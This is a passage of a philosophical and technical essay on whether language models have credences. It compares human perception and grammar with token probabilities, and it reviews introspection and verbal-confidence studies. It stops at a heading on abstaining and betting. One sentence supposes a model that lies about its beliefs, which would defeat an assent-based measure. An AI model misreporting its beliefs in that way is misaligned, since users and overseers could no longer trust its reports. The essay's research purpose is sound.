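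Fast movements scatter around the point a person aims at, so someone who aims for the middle of the target will sometimes touch the penalty circle. This rarely happens to someone with a steady hand, who can aim near the middle, but someone less steady should aim further from the penalty circle and accept sometimes missing the target altogether. Participants moved their aim away from the penalty circle when the penalty was larger or the circle was closer, and they earned nearly as much as was possible given their scatter. In a follow-up published in 2005, the researchers and their colleagues randomly displaced the image that showed people where their finger was. This made the outcome of each movement less predictable, and participants adjusted their aim to account for it.

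The uncertainty in these experiments came largely from people's hand movements, and practice may have taught them where to aim without giving them any estimate of how much their movements varied. In *Implicit Knowledge of Visual Uncertainty Guides Decisions with Asymmetric Outcomes*, Whiteley and Sahani (2008) addressed both problems by using a simple visual choice in which some mistakes carried larger penalties than others, and by withholding the immediate feedback from which observers might have learned a strategy.

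A made-up case shows how unequal penalties can help show whether someone uses her uncertainty as well as her best guess. She has to say whether a line is to the left or the right of a mark, and she loses four points for wrongly saying "right" but one for wrongly saying "left". She should therefore say "right" only if the probability that the line is to the right is above 0.8. If left and right are equally likely beforehand and her errors follow a normal distribution, the line has to appear at least 0.84 standard deviations to the right of the mark. This threshold is 0.84 mm in a clear display, where the standard deviation is 1 mm, and 1.68 mm in a blurry one, where it is 2 mm. If the line appears 1 mm to the right, she should say "right" in the clear display and "left" in the blurry one, although her best guess about its position is the same in both.

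Whiteley and Sahani's observers came close to the best strategy for the penalties they faced, so they must have combined something about their visual uncertainty with penalties that the experimenters had chosen. No disparity state can be combined with other information in this way. The integration was limited, though, because the penalties applied to the visual judgement itself. The experiment did not test whether observers could use the same uncertainty to assess an argument or plan for another day.

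### Whether perception assigns confidence

If visual uncertainty affects people's decisions, it may already be part of what they experience. The philosopher John Morrison defends this view in *Perceptual Confidence* (2016). When someone sees a figure approaching from far away, she may be only slightly more confident that it is her friend than that it is someone else, and her confidence rises as the figure gets closer. Morrison holds that the experience itself assigns these degrees of confidence, and that she adopts them by believing what she sees. On the rival view, the experience is just less detailed at a distance, and she works out how confident to be afterwards.

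In *If Perception Is Probabilistic, Why Does It Not Seem Probabilistic?* (2018), Ned Block objects to the view that perception represents probabilities. Neurons in the brain's motion area respond to a broad range of directions, so those that prefer vertical motion also respond somewhat to horizontal motion. One could read their activity as a set of probabilities for different directions. But when people look directly at something moving vertically in good conditions, its motion does not look at all horizontal. Defenders of probabilistic perception can reply that the visual system draws a single sample from the probabilities and that people experience only the sample. Block answers that sampling explains how people make perceptual decisions, not what they perceive. He thinks the best Bayesian account of perception does not require it to represent probabilities.

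Block's example is good evidence against a spread of probabilities in conscious experience. It is weaker evidence about unconscious processing, because people would not expect to notice such processing. Both sides can accept that the person ends up with a credence about whether the figure is her friend, which she can use to decide whether to wave. They disagree about where that credence arises.

### Graded judgements and unknown rules

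Judgements about grammar come in degrees too. Most English speakers accept "Which car did you say he fixed?" without hesitation, find "Which car did you wonder whether he fixed?" slightly odd, and reject "Which car did you meet the man who fixed?" In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) collected ratings of many sentences and found that the ratings formed a continuum. They argued that people's knowledge of grammar is itself probabilistic.

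Graded ratings alone do not show that the rule behind a judgement is graded. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know that a number is either odd or not. A sentence may likewise get a middling rating because it is long or describes something implausible, even if the rule is all or nothing.

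Speakers can rarely state the rules of their grammar, whether or not those rules are graded. They may not know the rules at all, and may simply speak in accordance with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this to a cyclist who rounds a corner in accordance with complicated equations that she doesn't know and doesn't need to know.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that speakers know the rules of grammar in much the way that a patient in psychoanalysis may know something he has repressed. On his account, when someone states a rule accurately, speakers often recognise it "from the inside", as the patient recognises his own belief. Stich doubted that this would happen very often, because most of the rules that linguists propose are too abstract and technical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if speakers recognise a rule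 when they reflect on it, they may not be using that knowledge in ordinary conversation.

### Knowledge of meaning

Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, makes a stronger case for knowledge of what words mean. In one of her examples, David and Natalia speak Spanish and English, while their friends Jane and Anne speak only English. David wants Natalia's help buying Jane a surprise present, but talking entirely in Spanish would seem rude, so he proposes a trip to the market to look for a "regalo". He combines his knowledge that the word means "gift" with his beliefs about who will understand it and his wishes to keep the secret and avoid giving offence.

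Such knowledge also helps listeners. If Anne says there is a bug in the room, Jane may ask whether she means an insect or a listening device, and use the answer to interpret the whole sentence. "John saw the man with binoculars" is structurally ambiguous, since either man could have the binoculars. A speaker can pause or stress a word to steer the listener towards one reading, even if she could not explain how the structure produces the two meanings. Waights Hickman argues that in all these cases facts about meaning serve as the speaker's reasons, and that only someone who knows a fact can respond to it as a reason.

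She also replies to Stich's example of the speaker who stores rule *r* but cannot use it to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She says the speaker really believes that Chomsky is mistaken if *r* is a rule of the language. To draw the conclusion, the speaker would need to know that *r* is a rule, and implicit knowledge of *r* does not provide that. Similarly, a man might unconsciously believe that women are oversensitive and accept that his analyst is right if he has this belief. He won't conclude that the analyst is right while the belief stays unconscious, but no one would infer from this that he lacks the belief.

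This explains why one inference fails, but not why the unconscious belief about women has a wider range of effects than implicit knowledge of meaning. The belief could lead the man to dismiss a colleague's complaint or vote against a candidate. Waights Hickman concedes that implicit knowledge of meaning is used only for speaking and understanding language, but replies that its content suits it to those tasks, much as knowing how to checkmate with two bishops is mainly useful in chess. She argues that within conversation it can serve any purpose a speaker has, such as impressing an audience or avoiding an insult.

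Waights Hickman's examples are most convincing for the meanings of words. David could easily have told someone what "regalo" means, so it is no surprise that he can reason with it. They are less convincing for the rules that combine words. To use the pause in the binoculars sentence, a speaker has to recognise two readings and know which one the pause favours. She points out that speakers can also trace the readings to different groupings of the words. This shows that they have access to the structure of a particular sentence, but not that they can reason from the general rule that assigns a meaning to each structure.

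### The human cases and the four tests

Against the four tests for a state that works like a credence, the human cases come out as follows:

| State | Serves unrelated tasks | Degree matters | Combines with a new premise | Varied evidence revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binocular disparity | No | Yes, for perceived depth | No | No |
| Visual uncertainty | Partly: perception and choices about what is seen | Yes | Partly: with newly set costs | Not tested in these experiments |
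| Scatter of one's own movements | No evidence beyond pointing | Yes | Partly: with newly set costs | Partly: after experience of altered feedback |
| Stored rules of grammar | No | Unclear | No | No evidence |
| Meanings of familiar words | Yes | Not tested by these examples | Yes | Yes |

Degree is the easiest test to pass, and the only one that disparity passes. Word meanings do well on the other tests, but the example of David is not evidence about degree, because he could have planned the trip to the market with a plain belief about "regalo".

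Visual uncertainty falls between disparity and an ordinary credence. Experimenters could next tell observers, truthfully, that a display was less reliable than it looked. If the observers became more cautious, they might have changed only their conscious opinion of the display, not the weights in their visual system. To find out whether the weights had also changed, the experimenters would have to test whether the surface looked different to the observers.

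## How a token probability could reach later reasoning

A language model assigns several probabilities that bear on any one fact, and they may not agree. Researchers have to decide which of them could be a credence before they can find out whether the model uses its confidence in reasoning.

### Candidate probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. The right answer is Paris, but the model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.55 and "London" 0.45. These are probabilities of single tokens. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the string gets longer. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. A long sentence stating that Paris hosted the Games is therefore much less probable than the single word "Paris", although it makes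 the same claim.

Researchers can instead ask "Did Paris host the 1900 Olympics?" and measure the probability of "yes". The probability that the model affirms the claim in any wording would be closest to a credence. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes attempts to compute this by grouping the strings that refer to the same event and adding up their probabilities. "Paris" and "It was Paris" clearly belong together, but it is unclear where "probably Paris" should go. Longer answers are even harder to group because they make several claims at once.

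One philosophical proposal, the Minimal Assent Connection, defines a model's credence using yes-or-no questions. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the ways of assenting when someone asks whether *p*, including phrases like "I couldn't agree more", and let $ds(p)$ be the total for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in *p* is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Keeling and Street reject this ratio because it leaves out replies such as "probably". The omission is deliberate. "I'm quite sure it was Paris" combines an assent with a comment on the speaker's confidence, and on this view the comment ought to match the credence, so it should not help to define it. That makes sense for studying hedges, since a measure of confidence that included them could not be used to check whether they were appropriate. But it does not help with a model that gives "yes" 70 per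 cent and "probably" 12 per cent. The word "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two scales.

The proposal does not require credences to be coherent. If a model's ratio is 0.8 for the claim that Paris hosted the Games and 0.4 for its negation, the model still has those credences, but they are irrational because they add up to more than 1. The proposal covers only beliefs a model reveals when asked, so it would give wrong results for a model that lied.

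A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't specify what effect the ratio has. The proposal's defenders hold that a stronger belief is harder to give up when new evidence or another belief conflicts with it. Yet a model could have a ratio of 0.9 for each of two claims, abandon one as soon as a user disagreed, and defend the other against good evidence. The ratio might be a credence, but experiments would have to show whether it behaves like one.

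### Words, answers and events

Wagner and Abend doubt that token probabilities are the right numbers to use as a model's estimates of how likely events are. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model continuing a story about a toss should reproduce how often people write "heads" in such stories, which may be more than 60 per cent of the time. A model predicting the toss should always answer "heads", because it will then be right 60 per cent of the time. If it answered "heads" on a random 60 per cent of occasions, it would be right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model should output 0.6 only when asked for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend call stating the probability in this way second-order prediction, and they recommend it over reading probabilities from the tokens.

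Chatbots first learn to continue text, and then developers train them to give good answers. Wagner and Abend argue that this second stage turns the model into a predictor, which should put nearly all its probability on its best guess however unsure it is. A probability of 0.99 for "Paris" might mean only that no other city was a better guess. Researchers usually call a model overconfident when its token probabilities exceed its share of correct answers. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because the two quantities were never supposed to match. Their argument also affects the Minimal Assent Connection. If a claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true, the most accurate policy is to always say "yes", which would make the ratio 1.

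*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) uses dice and cards, where the difference between certainty and probability is especially clear. A model can be certain that "4" is a valid answer when asked to roll a die, but the chance of rolling a 4 is one in six.

Plain text continuation also has problems. Wagner and Abend cite research in which models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probabilities models use when completing a text often differ from the known truth. Earlier events influence the predictions even when they are independent of the outcome, and multiple-choice tests do not detect this error. Some of the error may come from accurately imitating human writing,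 since many people write as though a run of heads made tails more likely.

Defenders of the Minimal Assent Connection think that training a model to be truthful makes it a better candidate for having beliefs, because a model that only imitates text is not aiming at the truth. But if Wagner and Abend are right, the same training makes token probabilities a worse measure of how strong those beliefs are.

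Wagner and Abend's argument is about an ideally trained model. In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the probabilities it learned from text, so a chatbot may still divide its probability between Paris and London when it is unsure. That split probably reflects both its uncertainty and the pressure to commit to an answer. Wagner and Abend also concede that the probabilities models state in words are often poorly calibrated.

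In this analysis, a writer's estimate of how likely an event is and the writer's goal, such as being accurate, together determine what the writer says. The estimate comes before the words and is separate from the probability of writing them. If a language model has anything like this estimate, it should be among the activations that produce the token probabilities.

### From one token to the next

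Suppose the model answering the Olympics question has 32 layers. At the last token of the question, the residual stream passes through all 32, and the model converts the result into probabilities of 0.55 for "Paris" and 0.45 for "London". The sampling program picks "Paris". The next step starts from the vector for "Paris", which is the same whether the probability was 0.55 or 0.99. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* that standard generation discards the rest of the distribution.

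But the model also has access to activations from earlier positions, which the software normally stores to avoid recomputing them. Attention heads in each layer can read the vectors that entered that layer at earlier positions. While the model processes the word "Paris", layer 10 can read the vector from the end of the question after it had passed through nine layers, and layer 32 can read it after 31. No layer can read the output of layer 32, because the model uses it only to compute the token probabilities. Later positions can therefore read some of the activations that led to the distribution, but they can't read the distribution itself.

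The precursors may be nearly as informative, since a model could have mostly settled the choice between Paris and London before the last layer. How early this happens matters because stored information can only move upwards through the layers. If signs of uncertainty first appear in the output of layer 12, later positions have twenty layers to read and use them. If they first appear in the output of layer 30, only layers 31 and 32 can read them, which leaves little room for further reasoning at that position.

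Written words do not have this limitation. If the model writes "probably Paris", the word "probably" becomes input to the first layer, so every layer at later positions can use it.

A model's confidence can reach its later reasoning by three routes: the sampled token, the stored activations, and any confidence the model has expressed in the text. The sampled token carries the least information. The word "Paris" suggests that Paris had a reasonable chance of being picked, but it doesn't show whether the probability was 0.55 or 0.99. A model that saw the results of a hundred separate runs, 55 with "Paris" and 45 with "London", could estimate the probability much better. Researchers already use repeated sampling this way to estimate a model's confidence from outside.

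Written confidence is the most flexible, because the model can combine it with anything else in the text, but it may not match the internal state it is meant to describe. Keeling and Street point out that a stated confidence is randomly sampled, so a model might write 95 per cent on one run and 80 per cent on the next. Its later reasoning could then depend on which number was sampled.

### The same answer at 0.55 and at 0.99

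Suppose the model answers "Paris" to the same question in two runs, with a probability of 0.55 in one and 0.99 in the other, and the two transcripts are identical. The model or its settings must differ between the runs, because at fixed settings an unaltered model's activations depend only on its weights and the text.

The easiest way to change a token's probability is to change the temperature. If only two cities are possible, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.04 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.55 to about 0.99. But temperature is applied after the last layer, so the stored activations stay the same. If the sampling program picks "Paris" in both runs, the model computes exactly the same logits for the next token. The higher probability can affect later reasoning only by making "Paris" more likely to be picked.

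Researchers could also intervene on the middle layers at the end of the question so that the model favours Paris more strongly, which would change the stored activations too. Suppose they then offer the model a bet that wins one point if Paris is right and loses three if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if the probability that Paris is right is above 0.75, so an agent with a credence of 0.99 should accept it and one with a credence of 0.55 should decline. If the model reliably accepts in one condition and declines in the other, the difference must have come through the stored activations, because the text is the same.

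Comparing ordinary questions is simpler but less conclusive. A model might bet more on the capital of France than on the birthplace of an obscure painter because the second question looks harder, and anyone reading the transcript could make the same judgement. Researchers can control for this by showing the transcript to a different, equally capable model. If the first model predicts its own errors better than the second model does, it is probably using more than the apparent difficulty of the questions.

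Even then, the model may not be using activations from when it answered. When someone offers the bet, it could reconsider the question and arrive at a similar degree of confidence, as people do when they can't remember how sure they were. This new estimate could still work as a credence, but the model would not have got it from the precursors of the first token probability.

### Passing on the distribution

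Some researchers have changed the generation process so that more of the distribution survives. Zhuang and colleagues' method, Mixture of Inputs, blends the vector for the sampled token with the vectors for the other candidates. The weight on token $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{H\,p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\,y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, and $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is, from 0 for certainty to 1 for equal probabilities across the whole vocabulary. The researchers choose $\beta$, and a higher value gives more weight to the sampled token. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, and the model samples "Paris" when the only other likely token is "London". The input to the next step would contain about 1.3 per cent "London" if the probabilities of "Paris" and "London" were 0.55 and 0.45, but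 only about 0.002 per cent if they were 0.99 and 0.01.

Zhuang and colleagues tested Mixture of Inputs on four models and four benchmarks covering mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, programming and science. It matched or beat standard generation in all 16 combinations, with an average gain of 1.8 percentage points. On two of the benchmarks they reported results from each method's best settings, which may have favoured Mixture of Inputs because it has an extra setting to adjust. Feeding back the probabilities alone, without extra weight on the sampled token, usually made performance worse. QwQ-32B's programming score, for example, fell from 76.3 to 53.4 per cent.

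*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) describes a related method in which the model receives a blend of several tokens while it reasons, then returns to ordinary generation.

The gains suggest that the distribution contains helpful information that models do not fully use in ordinary generation. They are weaker evidence that a model can treat this information as confidence. A trace of "London" in the input might help by keeping a second answer available, even if the model did not use that answer's probability.

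### Use by outside software

The software around a model can use token probabilities even if the model does not. It can change the temperature or use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, *p*. Keeling and Street note that a value near 0 makes a model give almost the same answer every time. A user might mistake this consistency, which comes from the setting, for confidence. They suggest a temperature of 1 and a *p* of 1 as the least distorting choices.

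Other programs use the probabilities to choose between complete answers. A reranker generates several answers and might keep the most probable one. An abstention threshold blocks answers whose probability is too low. If the threshold is 0.7, the user sees "Paris" when its probability is 0.99 and "I don't know" when it is 0.55. The model itself doesn't use the probability here, although the system appears to recognize when it is unsure. One could count the software as part of the system and say that the whole system uses the probability. That use would still be very narrow, because the program only compares the probability with a threshold that someone else chose.

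A program could also state in the prompt that the model's last answer had a probability of 0.55. The model might then use the figure to decide whether to take the bet, to advise the user to check a reference book, or to explain its doubts. It would be like the optician who reads a binocular disparity off an instrument. She can reason with the reading, but the state in her visual system remains isolated.

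### What integration and isolation predict

Strictly speaking, a standard language model cannot use its own token probabilities in its reasoning, because no later layer receives them. It may still use the activations that produce them, and those activations are better candidates for credences than the probabilities are.

Neither calibration nor the success of an abstention threshold can settle whether a token probability reaches later reasoning, since both are possible even if it doesn't. A correlation between low token probabilities and cautious wording is also weak evidence, because difficult questions might cause both.

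The two views make different predictions about experiments that control for what the text reveals:

| Experiment | If the internal state is isolated | If it is integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Change the internal state but keep the question and answer the same | Later bets, hedges and plans stay the same | They change in the appropriate direction |
| Vary the size of the change | No graded effect after the answer | Larger changes in confidence have larger effects on later choices |
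| Introduce a new payoff or premise | The model relies on cues in the text | The model combines the new information with its confidence |
| Give the same transcript to an equally capable model | It predicts the first model's errors about as well | The first model predicts its own errors better |

For example, suppose the penalty for losing the bet drops from three points to one. The break-even probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so a model with a credence of 0.55 should now accept. If its confidence is integrated, it should switch without any practice on the new bet. A fixed habit of declining bets on difficult questions would not produce the switch.

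A model might also fail such a test because it computes its confidence so late that few layers remain to use it. To check this, researchers could let the model write its confidence down before betting. If it bets well only after writing it down, it is probably relying on the written words. Researchers could then change "probably Paris" to "certainly Paris" and see whether the model accepts a riskier bet.

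## Comparing what models say with the probabilities they assign

The most direct way to test whether a model has access to its own probabilities is to ask it and compare its answers with probabilities measured separately. Grammar is a convenient subject for this test, and it was Stich's best-known example of information that people store but cannot report. Anyone who runs an open model can see the exact probability it assigns to a sentence, whereas nobody can observe the rules of grammar directly in a speaker's brain.

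### Asking about sentences and measuring them

Linguists test grammatical knowledge with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model's probability for a whole sentence, called its string probability, is low if the sentence is long or unusual, even if it is grammatical. But the sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words, so a higher probability for the first suggests that the model has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects. The strength of the preference is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

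$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If the first sentence is ten times as probable as the second, this comes to about 2.3.

The alternative is to show the model both sentences, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Both methods use token probabilities, but the first measures how likely the model is to write each sentence, while the second measures how likely it is to give each answer about them. If the model based its answers on the probabilities it assigns to the sentences, the two methods would agree.

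Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models' answers to questions often did not match the probabilities they assigned to strings of text. They gave six models four tasks, which ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to judging grammar. In one task, the model had to choose between "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". String probabilities nearly always gave more accurate results than questions, and the two measures agreed less as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy suggested treating string probabilities as a model's competence, meaning the knowledge it has, and its answers as its performance, which may fall short of that knowledge.

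A wrong answer may only mean that the model had trouble with the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare this to young children failing psychological tests because they don't understand what the psychologist wants. The gap between the results of questioning models and of measuring their probabilities was largest in models that were smaller or had less training. A fair test of self-knowledge therefore needs models that can handle the questions.

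### Whether models know their own grammar best

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Their grammar experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight ways of asking about them. When a question offered a choice between two sentences, they asked it in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first. With $p_1$ as the prompt that puts $S_1$ first and $p_2$ as the reverse, the strength of the stated preference is

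$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{“1”} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{“2”} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{“2”} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{“1”} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Suppose a model gives $S_1$ a probability of 0.9 when it comes first but only 0.4 when it comes second. The two log-odds terms are about 2.2 and −0.4, so their average is 0.9, a fairly mild preference for $S_1$.

All the models did better than chance by both methods, and those with at least 70 billion parameters did better when answering questions, so they could evidently follow the instructions. But the methods agreed only weakly about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The correlation between the strengths of the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. At a correlation of 0.25, a model's string probabilities account for about 6 per cent of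 the variation in its answers.

A weak link between a model's answers and its probabilities could still be genuine. If the answers draw on the model's own probabilities, they should match those better than they match another model's. But every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so its answers might match its own probabilities better even without special access to them. Song and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage beyond what similarity would explain. Some of their models differed only in the random numbers from which training began.

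The researchers found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of a twin, or of a related model, about as well as its own. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models, and the difference in correlation was just 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

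The second experiment used word prediction, which is closer to what models do in training. It had four datasets of 1,000 items, and each item offered two possible next words. Two datasets came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two contained grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, which have no right answer, so there was less reason to expect all the models to agree. Again, models with more similar probabilities matched each other better, but no model had privileged access to its own probabilities.

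Song and colleagues conclude that models' answers reflect real knowledge of language, but not the same knowledge that produces their string probabilities. Their comparison between models should be read with caution, because the near-twins, which gave the closest comparisons, all came from one family, OLMo-2. These models were also among the least suited to answering questions, since they had 7 or 13 billion parameters and no training in following instructions.

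The other reason is statistical. Suppose a model's answers come from its own string probabilities, but with so much noise that the correlation is only 0.2. A second model's probabilities correlate at 0.9 with the first model's. If the noise is unrelated to the second model's probabilities, the first model's answers will correlate with them at 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The imperfect similarity between the two models' probabilities explains the whole drop from 0.2, which leaves no extra self-advantage for the test to detect. The low correlation within each model is therefore better evidence than the missing self-advantage, because it shows that the answers are, at best, a very noisy reading of the probabilities.

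### Producing and understanding

A newer study, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), gives a different reason to think that models' answers don't always match the probabilities they assign to strings. It tested models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to a friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The study used 282 pairs like this, with eight ways of marking stress in text, such as capitals and italics.

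String probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in all 17 models. When asked to choose between the sentences, smaller models did poorly, but some larger ones gave answers that were far more accurate than their string probabilities. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best result, at 95.3 per cent. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that questions generally gave more accurate results than direct probabilities on inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all".

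Pasternak attributes this to models seldom putting a word in bold or capitals unprompted, which lowers the probability of both sentences and obscures the difference between them. When the model only has to judge the sentences, it doesn't matter how unlikely it would be to write them. To test this, Pasternak marked stress with random symbols such as "$:#book#:$", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell more for string probabilities than for forced choices. Forced choices were significantly more accurate in twelve comparisons, up from five with ordinary markers.

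Pasternak stresses that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on null results. Even if it is right, a model's answers to questions could be as good a guide to what it knows about language as the probabilities it assigns to strings. A model has to interpret input as well as produce output, and it may use different knowledge for each. Questions would then test something like comprehension, while string probabilities would test production.

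If anything, this suggests that models lack access to their string probabilities, since answers that merely copied the string comparison could not be much more accurate than the comparison itself. Together, the two studies make string probabilities look more isolated than a speaker's stored grammar. Speakers can't state most of their grammatical rules, but the rules help determine which sentences sound right to them, whereas a model's string probabilities may have little influence even on its judgements of the same sentences.

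### Predicting their own behaviour

Models may need practice at reporting on themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to imagined prompts. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of the answer it would write. To give both models equal evidence, the researchers trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. In two such comparisons, models predicted their own behaviour correctly 48.5 and 49.4 per cent of the time, while the other models predicted it correctly 31.8 and 36.6 per cent of the time.

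The predictions also tracked probabilities to some extent. If a model would write "Paris" on 55 runs in 100 and "London" on the rest, a calibrated self-prediction should assign about 55% to "Paris" and 45% to "London". Training cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. However, the method did not work on more complex tasks.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out what it would write and then reporting the relevant feature. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that this would involve privileged access, but they say introspection also requires the model to represent its internal states as its own. They point out that judging whether a review is positive depends on internal states too, yet nobody calls that introspection. A credence does not have to meet this condition. For example, someone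 can take an umbrella because she is fairly confident of rain without thinking about her confidence.

Song and colleagues object that Binder's team did not control for similarity between models. Another model might do worse simply because it is a different kind of model, however much it learns about the first one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but finds no evidence here that they are aware of their own processing.

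Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from those of unrelated models, even when the unrelated models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same claims. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models' descriptions of their own tendencies with a baseline taken from other models' behaviour. It found that the descriptions were generic and were no better in more capable models.

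Models should not be able to report their temperature directly, because it affects their later computation only through the sampled words. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

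The researchers compare a model that infers the temperature from the text to a patient who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer. He is right about his own body, but a nurse could have read the same thermometer. The researchers propose calling a system's access to its own states introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same or less computation.

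### Confidence in factual answers

For questions of fact, researchers usually ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be correct, then compare this verbal confidence with the token probability of the answer. Most of them test which of the two is better calibrated, and their results conflict. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how researchers measure the two, even for identical answers.

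Calibration can't show whether a model's stated confidence is related to its token probabilities, because two unrelated measures can both be calibrated. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70 per cent confidence every time. Its token probabilities are 0.9 on half of the questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 on the other half, of which it gets 25 right. Both measures are perfectly calibrated, but the stated confidence stays the same when the token probability changes.

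Small models tend to state nearly the same confidence for every answer, and that confidence is too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when asked for a percentage. Their token probabilities carry some information about which answers are correct, but their stated confidence hardly reflects it.

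The link may be closer in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the confidence these models state and a measure based on token probabilities. For each piece of reasoning, the measure is the total probability of words associated with correct reasoning minus the total for words associated with errors. It does not use the probability of the answer. Any reader could pick up some of the same signs from the words in the text.

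Researchers can avoid single-token probabilities by sampling many answers and checking how often they agree. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a second model to compare each sentence of an answer with 20 further responses. The second model scores a response 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. Confidence in the sentence is 1 minus the average score. If 12 responses support the claim that Paris hosted the 1900 Olympics, 6 contradict it and 2 do not mention it, the average is 7/20 and the confidence is 0.65. This method counts "Paris" and "It was Paris" as the same answer, which a comparison of token probabilities does not.

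A model that expressed this confidence faithfully would hedge when its samples disagreed and speak plainly when they agreed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well a model's wording matches its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *MetaFaith* (2025) tried several other measures of confidence, including asking models for a number, and found that they also tended to match the models' wording poorly. A model's stated percentage may therefore conflict with its own choice of "probably" or "certainly".

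### Matches without access, and mismatches without isolation

Even a high correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities would not show that the model uses those probabilities to report its confidence. Training could teach it to give well-known facts high token probabilities and, separately, to sound confident about them. Its reports would then correlate with its probabilities without depending on them.

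Singh and colleagues found such a case when they re-examined an experiment on the strength of models' beliefs. In the original experiment, a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France might be given a text that said the capital was Rome. The researchers measured from its activations how strongly it represented each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the level for the true answer 46 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 50 per cent of the time without access to the later layers, where any conflict between the answers would arise. The model's success is therefore not evidence that it had inspected the strength of its beliefs.

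A mismatch is also hard to interpret because the stated confidence may come from an estimate other than the token probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states behind verbal confidence explain much of the variation in it that token probabilities do not. They think these states evaluate the quality of the answer more broadly. If so, a model could have a usable degree of confidence that is neither its token probability nor a reading of it.

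A credence can also affect what a model does, not just what it reports. A model that says "almost certain" about everything might still look up the answers it is least sure of, or refuse to bet on them. Experimenters can test this by penalizing wrong answers and letting the model choose whether to answer.

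## Experiments on abstaining and betting

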